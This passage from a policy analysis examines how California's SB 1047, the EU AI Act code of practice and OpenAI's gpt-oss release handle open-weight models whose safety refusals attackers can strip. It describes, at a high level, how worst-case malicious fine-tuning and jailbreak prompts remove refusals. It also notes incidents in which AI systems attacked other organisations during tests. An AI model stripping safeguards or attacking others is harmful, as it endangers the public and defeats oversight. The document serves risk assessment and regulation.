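| "Reasonably exclude" became "reasonable assurance" and then "reasonable care" | Developers no longer had to vouch for every modified copy | Whether it is careful to publish weights whose safeguards come off easily |
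| Full shutdown covered only copies the developer controls | Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy | The duties on safeguards and release |
| Fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million made the fine-tuner responsible | Small companies feared acquiring duties, and original developers feared answering for heavily retrained models | Cheap fine-tuning, which is enough to remove refusals |
| Harm counted only if the developer's own actions caused or materially enabled it | Developers feared blame for harm an attacker could have done anyway | Models that give an attacker real additional help |
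| Civil penalties for developers required actual harm or an imminent threat | Developers feared fines for minor violations | Court orders before any harm, and damages after it |

After the shutdown amendment, the kill switch was no longer a reason to call SB 1047 a ban. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to a late version of the bill, confirms that it did not require shutting down copies in other people's hands.

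The standard of care took longer to change. A marked-up text from the California Legislature shows "reasonably exclude the possibility" replaced by "provide reasonable assurance", which became "reasonable care" in August. A developer who gives assurance is vouching for how safe the model and its derivatives will be, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's own conduct. Nathan Calvin, counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer can meet that standard even if somebody misuses its model.

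Reasonable care is also the usual test in negligence law. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", so developers had this duty even without the bill. The bill added factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' plans for similarly powerful models, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks.

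In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy analyst Dean Ball thought the August text left developers too exposed to liability. He had hoped that a good safety plan would largely settle whether a developer was liable. Without that, he feared that courts would in practice impose strict liability, holding developers liable for harm however careful they had been, and that open developers would suffer most. He also noted that developers had to report every year on how their safety plans might fall short, which for an open-weight developer amounted to a compulsory admission that its models were less secure than closed ones.

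Ball also raised the technical problem that the bill gave no guidance on whether reasonable care required a safeguard that makes a model harder to misuse but also less useful. One such safeguard, Tampering Attack Resistance, lowered the general knowledge scores of the models it protected.

The ban on risky releases kept its own standard. In June it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm, which the final text changed to "will cause or materially enable". The new wording is narrower, but it still concerns the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions. A developer that had done everything feasible might still have had to keep the weights private, so the move to reasonable care did not resolve Lee's objection.

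The fine-tuning amendment helped the people who adapt models more than those who publish them. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure. For the original developer, the threshold worked like an attacker budget, C, of $10 million in computing. That is about 50,000 times the cost of the attack on the small model in *Deep Ignorance*, and no known safeguard comes close to withstanding an attack with that budget.

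In AGORA's unofficial copy of the bill, a fine-tuned version counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this would exclude cheaper fine-tuning and remove most of the objection, but neither side seems to have read it that way. Ball assumed that developers had to guard against other people's fine-tuned versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuning below $10 million. Even on the literal reading, a prosecutor could have argued that releasing the original model had materially enabled the harm.

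The amendment on causation probably helped open developers the most. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer has not materially enabled the harm. In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions. This brings the bill close to a marginal-risk test.

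The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In June the committee had worried that such information might itself have come from another advanced model. The final text therefore did not count information as available elsewhere if it was available only from covered models, so developers could not use one large release to excuse the next. But the general test of causation might have brought the problem back. An attacker who already has one dangerous open model can do the same harm without a second, and the second model's developer could argue this in court.

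### "They should have been stopped"

Wiener responded to the charge by telling the San Francisco audience in July 2024, "My goal is not to shut down open source." The amendments support his account of his intent, but they don't settle what the bill would have done, since a law can create a de facto ban even if no one intended it to.

Mowshowitz argued that fine-tuning by a stranger was not enough to make the developer liable. The harm also had to be one that the attacker could not have caused by other means, and it had to result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care. On his reading, Meta would have no problem under the bill even if it could do nothing to stop misuse of a Llama model, as long as the misuse added nothing to what criminals could already do.

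He accepted that the bill would still block a release if a developer found that its model would make a catastrophe substantially more likely, couldn't reduce that risk by taking reasonable care, and wanted to publish anyway. Mowshowitz thought the developer should wait until it had solved the problem. In his view, the bill would hold back open models more than closed ones only to the extent that they were more dangerous. He had told Lee more bluntly, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

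On this argument, the bill could work as a capability ceiling, but the ceiling is justified. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to every rule that stops any open release. It is a weaker reply to Lee, who also worried about releases that are safe but hard to defend in advance. A company that expects a long argument over the word "reasonable" may withhold a harmless model, so nobody can infer from the withholding whether the model was dangerous.

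Ball disagreed with the bill's supporters less about its logic than about how dangerous models already were. He wrote that if models became so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing was wildly irresponsible, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond, but he did not think this had happened by 2024. He wanted the supporters to meet a high burden of proof before the state changed the rules for software, while they thought a developer should have to investigate before making a release it couldn't take back.

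### Would reasonable care have forbidden a release?

A hypothetical case shows how much the bill's final text left to judgement. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing and uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model called Elm. The bill covers Elm, whose only safeguard is ordinary refusal training that anyone can remove in ten minutes. The developer removes this safeguard from a test copy, as its safety plan requires, and finds that the copy can help a moderately skilled programmer attack a power grid. The developer wants to publish the weights, but nobody has yet established how much of that help the programmer could get from other tools.

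There is a good argument that this falls short of reasonable care. The developer knows that someone will remove the refusals. The bill's definition of a modification mentions the removal of safeguards, so it would be hard to call a safeguard "appropriate" for derivatives if it disappears as soon as someone makes one. The developer could also offer Elm as a hosted service, which would be safer. If a court compared its precautions with those of closed developers with similar models, they would look inferior. Arguing that no better safeguard exists for open weights would not help the developer much, because when no precaution makes an activity reasonably safe, a court can ask whether a careful person would have done it at all.

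The developer also has a reasonable defence. Reasonable care does not require it to guarantee that no harm occurs. A developer that has tested a copy of its model with the safeguards removed and published the results has investigated more thoroughly than most open-weight developers do, so its precautions would look better than theirs if the court made that comparison. The attacker is a criminal who made his own decision, and if he could have got the same help elsewhere, the developer may not have materially enabled the harm. The test also allows for benefits. Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, was confident that reasonable care weighs costs against benefits, which would resolve Lee's doubt about whether a developer could cite the people who would use the model for defence.

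In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this kind of weighing in a formula that lawyers still cite. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. For Elm, the precaution is to host the model and keep the weights private. Suppose this would cost the developer and the public $40 million in lost benefits, and the harm to avoid is a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, the lowest figure in the bill. B then equals P times L when P is 8%. If open release adds more than an 8% chance of such an attack, the careful choice is to keep the weights private, and if it adds less, the developer can publish them. This threshold would be much lower for a harm with mass casualties and higher for a model with great benefits for hospitals or small companies.

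Nobody knows how to measure P for a model like Elm with anything like that precision, and courts don't apply the formula mechanically. But the formula does show that whether the developer can release Elm depends on how much a stripped Elm adds to what attackers can already do, not just on whether its refusals can be removed. If it adds little, the developer can release it without a durable safeguard. If it adds a great deal, releasing it would probably violate the duty of reasonable care, at least until someone invents a better safeguard, so the bill would have had the same effect on such a model as a ban.

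The developer could have decided for itself whether to release the weights, without applying for a licence. The attorney general could have asked a court to block the release in advance, but would have had to make the case for it. If the developer released the weights and a critical harm followed, a first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of computing, or $15 million for Elm. Damages could be far larger, since the harm itself would run to $500 million or more. Given that risk, a cautious company might well keep the weights private even if it expected to win in court, while a bolder one might publish them and rely on the difficulty of proving causation.

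No court ever had to choose between these arguments, because the bill did not become law.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open-weight models. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

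Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The veto therefore doesn't show that he agreed the bill would ban open weights, though its critics got the result they wanted. A law that followed his reasoning and looked at danger regardless of size could even have been worse for some open developers. The bill's $100 million threshold left almost all of them out, while such a law might have covered smaller models that are cheap to train and easy to publish.

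In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires safeguards to survive tampering before a developer can release a model's weights.

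## The European code of practice: "sufficiently robust" safeguards

The European Union has gone further than California or New York. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, whether the weights are open or closed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. An official code of practice on how to comply with the Act explicitly mentions fine-tuning attacks.

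### Which open models lose their exemptions

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text, presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also include a model trained with less computation if its abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. California's SB 1047 would have set the threshold ten times higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 fell below that threshold but is well above the European one.

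Open-source developers of less powerful models need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. To qualify for this exemption, they must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publish the weights along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for that classification or learning that it will, according to law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Article 52. Whether or not it publishes the weights, it must also run adversarial tests on the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds and report serious incidents.

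The Act doesn't specify how much testing and risk reduction would be enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts, and only its Safety and Security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it can show compliance by other adequate means.

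### What the robustness measure requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) were the experts who led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to use appropriate safety mitigations, which includes making them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, without changing its weights. Developers must also take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy".

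The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "sufficiently". The best guide to its meaning is the purpose of the commitment that contains the measure, which is to keep the model's systemic risks acceptable. A safeguard is therefore robust enough if the risk stays acceptable under realistic attacks on that safeguard. If the risk would be acceptable with no safeguard, the safeguard hardly needs to be robust.

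The reference to release strategy makes the "sufficiently robust" standard stricter for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy. Samwald and colleagues also list examples of mitigations, and some of them, such as monitoring what users type, don't work on downloaded copies. The list also includes withholding the weights at first and filtering the training data, though its example of filtering targets data that teaches bad tendencies, not dangerous facts. Since the list is only illustrative, a developer could still rely on the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

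The chapter sets no attacker budget for tampering. It is much more exact about the theft of weights before release, where developers must plan for attackers that include a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. For tests of dangerous ability, it instead requires developers to match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the developer's own risk scenarios, and it names fine-tuning as one way to draw out what a model can do. So the developer in effect chooses C, the attacker's budget, when it writes the scenarios. A developer that imagines a lone amateur will test against a much weaker opponent than one that imagines a well-funded group.

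How thoroughly a developer must test a safeguard depends on how much its case for release relies on that safeguard. The developer must also report the model's risk both with mitigations in place and with its capabilities fully elicited. In the notation used earlier, this is close to requiring both S, with the safeguards intact, and K(C), after an attack.

### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

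Before release, the developer writes a framework that divides each risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached. The developer must set tiers for four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. The developer then explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why.

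The code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of what the model can do and for safeguards that people bypass or disable. The chapter lists both the release strategy and guardrails that an adversary can remove among possible sources of risk. A developer that relied on ordinary refusals to safeguard an open-weight model would find it very hard to justify a small margin.

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw or recall one already released, as far as necessary. It must also add mitigations and repeat the assessment. A recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so controlling the risk of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the decision before publication.

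The developer makes that decision itself and doesn't need a licence. It formally bears the burden of proof, but it is also the first to judge whether it has met that burden. It must usually involve outside evaluators, and it must send a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim version. That timing suits a hosted model, because the company can switch it off if the AI Office disagrees. With open weights, the objection could arrive after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

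There is a lighter route for models that resemble one already considered safe. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know it well, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three things hold:

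- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

Such a model can skip outside evaluation, for example. This helps a developer that updates an open model without making it more dangerous. It would help much less if the developer wanted to publish the weights of a model it had only hosted, even with identical benchmark scores, because the public could then remove safeguards that the company used to control. The route also leaves less room than a pure marginal-risk test for risk to build up from one release to the next, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment probably can't serve as the reference for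 the next one, although the chapter does not spell this out.

### A risk test that can act as a ceiling

The robustness measure is not a strict durability requirement, because under the Code durability is only one input to a judgement about risk. But for open weights with safeguards that come off easily, the other inputs leave a developer little room. If T is the highest ability the developer considers acceptable and s is its safety margin, the condition for release becomes roughly

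K(C) + s < T

This is the capability ceiling described earlier, lowered by the margin.

Suppose a developer has two models, Fir and Hazel, measured on the earlier scale from 0 to 100. Both have ordinary refusals that hold their dangerous ability at 20 until somebody removes them. The developer has set T at 60 and s at 10. Without the refusals, Fir reaches 40. Adding the margin gives 50, which is below T, so the developer can publish the weights. It should report that the refusals are easy to remove, but this isn't a reason to withhold the weights, because its case doesn't depend on the refusals.

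Hazel reaches 85, which the margin raises to 95. The developer may still be able to offer Hazel as a hosted service, if its filters and monitoring keep users near 20. It can't publish the weights unless it can bring K(C) below 50, perhaps by retraining the model on filtered data. For a cyber risk, no known method would do that. The effect on Hazel is the same as a ban. Birch, the invented model that reached 58 in the first section, would also fail here, though it passed a plain ceiling of 60.

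The ceiling is unusual because the developer sets it. A rival that set T at 100 could publish Hazel and say it had followed its own framework. It would have to justify that number to the AI Office, and the Commission could reject the justification, but the chapter doesn't fix the number in advance. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The Code improves on this by making the second company explain itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the two reach the same answer.

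A developer could also argue that Hazel adds little because similar help is already available. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss. The chapter has no formal marginal-risk test for releases, but it describes the weapons and cyber risks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and it lists the abilities of other models on the market among what a developer might study. It makes the comparison explicit only in its rules on theft, which exempt a model from the security duties if it is weaker than at least one published open-weight model.

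### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Mistral is best known for open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI have released some, so at least three companies that publish weights accepted the robustness wording. None of the signatories Soares names is Chinese, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

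No open-weight developer seems to have said publicly that Measure 5.1 would prevent it from publishing a particular model. Much of the advice for the open-source community has been practical. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide posted on Hugging Face, is meant to help developers work out which rules apply to them and how to comply. The lack of louder protest is only weak evidence that the measure is harmless, since a company could raise its objections privately with regulators or wait to see how the Commission interprets "sufficiently".

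### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In extreme cases, the Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

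So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It made its first legally binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. Mondaq puts the number of copyright recipients at more than 30. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen confirmed that the companies questioned included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

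*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. In those incidents, the companies' own systems attacked other organisations during tests; no strangers had tampered with published weights. As of that date, there was no public record of the Commission blocking, restricting or recalling an open-weight model, or fining any developer under these rules, so nobody outside the Commission knows how it would treat a model like Hazel. Virkkunen gave a hint by telling reporters that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but that remark was about AI companies in general and was not a ruling on open weights.

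The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 six days before the enforcement powers began, so this major release also did not become an early test. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the model as close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. The duties already applied when it was released, and the Commission could still examine it. However, a British test found its cyber abilities far behind the frontier, so it might pass a risk test even with its safeguards removed.

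European researchers have started testing Chinese open-weight models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is comparing their abilities and risks with those of American and European models, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency is running its own experiments. The research centre runs the models on its own secure computers, as anyone with enough hardware can, and did not negotiate special access with the Chinese developers. European officials can therefore measure what a published model does without its safeguards, even if its developer never signed the Code.

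## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a release judged by what an attacker could add

A developer that follows the European code has to justify a release partly by what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. OpenAI published such a justification in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the models' refusals, so it removed them from a test copy of the larger model and trained that copy to be as dangerous as possible. This is a demanding pre-release test, and it doesn't require any safeguard to withstand tampering.

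OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company wanted to answer before release:

- Could attackers fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance the biological abilities available from open models?

"High" is a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model.

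### The developer as attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test, called malicious fine-tuning. The paper notes that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In the notation used earlier, those developers measured S, while OpenAI wanted to estimate K(C), the most an attacker with budget C could get out of the model.

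The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That is at least 5,000 times the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. However, the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The test had four parts:

1. The researchers removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for the desired kind of answer. Here the reward was for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general scientific ability.
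2. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialised data. Some of the data consisted of laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. They added these because early experiments had shown that debugging protocols was where the model was furthest behind human experts.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions.
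4. They compared the results with o3, a closed model, and in biology also with human experts and three leading open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The comparison with o3 was a rough test of the threshold. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss weaker than o3 should be below High too.

### What the tests found

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One had multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. Another required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model had to find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench set the same task with 52 unpublished protocols from experts' own work.

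The table gives the scores as percentages. The model scores are from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an automated summary that transcribes the paper's charts.

| Test | gpt-oss before the attack | After malicious fine-tuning | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
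| Long answers on threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The fine-tuned model did very well on written questions. Even on practical knowledge, every model beat the 63% that OpenAI gives for a strong individual expert, and the 80% is what a group of experts scored by pooling their answers. The model was well below the experts only at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, so much of the case that it was not High rests on the two tests of that skill.

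Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on the practical knowledge test. In the charts, that gap is for the maliciously fine-tuned copy with a browser. Before the attack, gpt-oss was 8.9 points behind, so Zhang's figure makes it sound closer to the frontier than it was. The text of the original paper puts the fine-tuned copy one point ahead of o3 on this test, while the charts and the model card both put o3 first. The difference is small either way, and some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

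Zhang also writes that the study concluded the release could add new biological risk. Wallace and colleagues say more mildly that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but does not significantly advance the frontier.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. These results support OpenAI's argument less strongly, since matching o3 leaves less room for error than scoring below it.

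In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

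OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI considers threat models, available safeguards and other evidence, as well as test scores, when judging a release's risk. The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

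### One model under three rules

OpenAI's two questions correspond to two of the rules defined at the start. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could reach High, which tests a capability ceiling, K(C) < T. It also asked whether the release would advance what open models can do, which is a marginal-risk test, K(C) − K0 < m, where K0 is the ability already available and m is the tolerance. It did not ask whether K(C) stayed equal to S, the condition for meeting a durability requirement.

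The long answers on threats show why this matters. If the test score stands in for dangerous ability, then:

- S = 0, because the released model refused every question.
- K(C) = 71.5, because the attack removed the refusals and improved the answers.
- K0 = 76.8, because Qwen 3 was already public and answered these questions once the researchers used prompts that got around its refusals.

The safeguard failed completely, but K(C) − K0 is −5.3. On this measure, an attacker gained nothing from gpt-oss beyond what Qwen 3 already offered, so the model passes a marginal-risk test with any positive tolerance.

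The threshold, T, determines whether a durability requirement would have blocked the release. If T is OpenAI's High level, gpt-oss is below it and the requirement doesn't apply, as with the invented model Birch. If a legislator set T at 60 on this test, the requirement would apply. Like Cedar, gpt-oss would then fail the durability requirement but pass the marginal-risk test, because blocking its release would deny attackers very little.

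The other tests are less favourable. The fine-tuned model beat the best existing open model by 1.1 points on practical knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. It would pass every test with a tolerance, m, of 10 points, but fail on TroubleshootingBench with a tolerance of 5. OpenAI gave no figure for m. It asked whether the advance was significant, which left the company to decide how large an advance was acceptable.

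These differences probably overstate what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so an attacker could have got better results from those models than the table shows. In the fairest comparison, which tested the released gpt-oss without a browser, another open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

### Who chooses the attacker

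OpenAI chose the attacker against which it tested its own model, and in this case it chose a strong one. It used its best internal training methods, which few criminals could match, and the imagined budget was close to the most that a sensible rule could require. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour costs $2, that is $4.2 million, itself a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker therefore differed from someone who could train a similar model from scratch mostly in skill and data.

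METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider better-funded actors. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A criminal who started from those weights would need very little money. The attacker budget in a test covers only what one person spends, but people who use open weights build on each other's work, so someone else may already have paid for some of the most expensive steps.

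Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run any tests, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could still pick a weak attacker, but outsiders would see the choice and could compare it with other developers'.

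Outside review is another reply to this objection, and it improved OpenAI's test. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. On METR's advice, it added the training data on faulty protocols. It also fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance.

But the review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

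The review also did not cover the threshold for High. When METR asked what results would count, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or its reasoning for them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had attacked the model, but not how close the result came to the threshold. The missing threshold matters most for ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not earlier beaten the expert baseline. gpt-oss was well short of High if a model must beat experts on every test, but it may have been much closer if three out of four is enough.

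METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across releases. As a compromise, it suggests they could share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing starts. A regulator could require this without requiring any durable safeguard.

### A measurement that goes out of date

Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on K(C), because it shows what one group managed to get out of the model at one time. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They add that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

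They have some evidence that more biology text would not bring quick gains. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two still performed about equally well on biology tests. Casper and colleagues' earlier remark that filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss rests on this study. The result is weak evidence about stricter filtering, though, because halving several biology datasets is far milder than removing almost everything dangerous, as *Deep Ignorance* tried to do.

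The weights stay the same after release, while the methods for attacking them improve and get cheaper. At the faster of the two rates used earlier to estimate the cost of removing safeguards, a factor of 4.2 a year, an attack that cost $1 million in August 2025 would cost about $57,000 two years later. An open-weight developer can repeat its tests with better tools, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

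The obvious response is a safety margin like the one in the European code, but the margin for gpt-oss is hard to work out. The fine-tuned model was 11 points behind o3 on ProtocolQA but only about one point behind on practical knowledge, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far o3 was from High. There is also no established way to predict how much tools will improve in two years, so any figure for the margin would be partly a guess.

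Old models may also matter less as attackers get better ones to choose from. Zhang reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, set records in searching and browsing. A criminal in 2026 has less reason to spend a million dollars on gpt-oss. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but only because other open models keep getting more capable.

### When the baseline rises

The baseline rose while OpenAI was still testing. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. In the model card, OpenAI cites their progress as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. Other companies' earlier releases had strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, even though its weights and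 the attack were unchanged.

Those companies may not have been as careful, since Casper and colleagues knew of such a test only for gpt-oss. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025, so it doesn't show how common such tests became in 2026. Still, a developer using a marginal-risk test may be comparing its model with others that nobody tested in the same way, which means the least cautious developer can raise K0 for everyone.

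Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to high or critical levels without any single large step. They write that developers should therefore consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

One possible remedy is a cumulative review, which measures every release against the ability available on a fixed date. In the invented example at the start, models at 64, 73 and 82 passed one after another. With the baseline fixed at 55 and a tolerance of 10, the model at 64 still passes, but the one at 73 fails because it exceeds the baseline by 18.

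Cumulative review runs into difficulty when a developer outside the regulator's reach publishes a model that scores 73 anyway. Blocking another model with the same score would then protect nobody from the first one, and it would penalise the developer that followed the rules. Blocking the second model may still have a small benefit, because it could be easier to run or fine-tune, and Wallace and colleagues note that their test scores do not capture such differences. Cumulative review therefore works best if it covers most of the developers who could raise the baseline.

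A capability ceiling avoids the problem because it does not depend on K0. OpenAI asked both questions, so by its own standard it could not justify publishing a model that an attacker could bring to High, however many models its rivals had released. How well this protects depends on the threshold, which OpenAI sets, applies and keeps partly secret.

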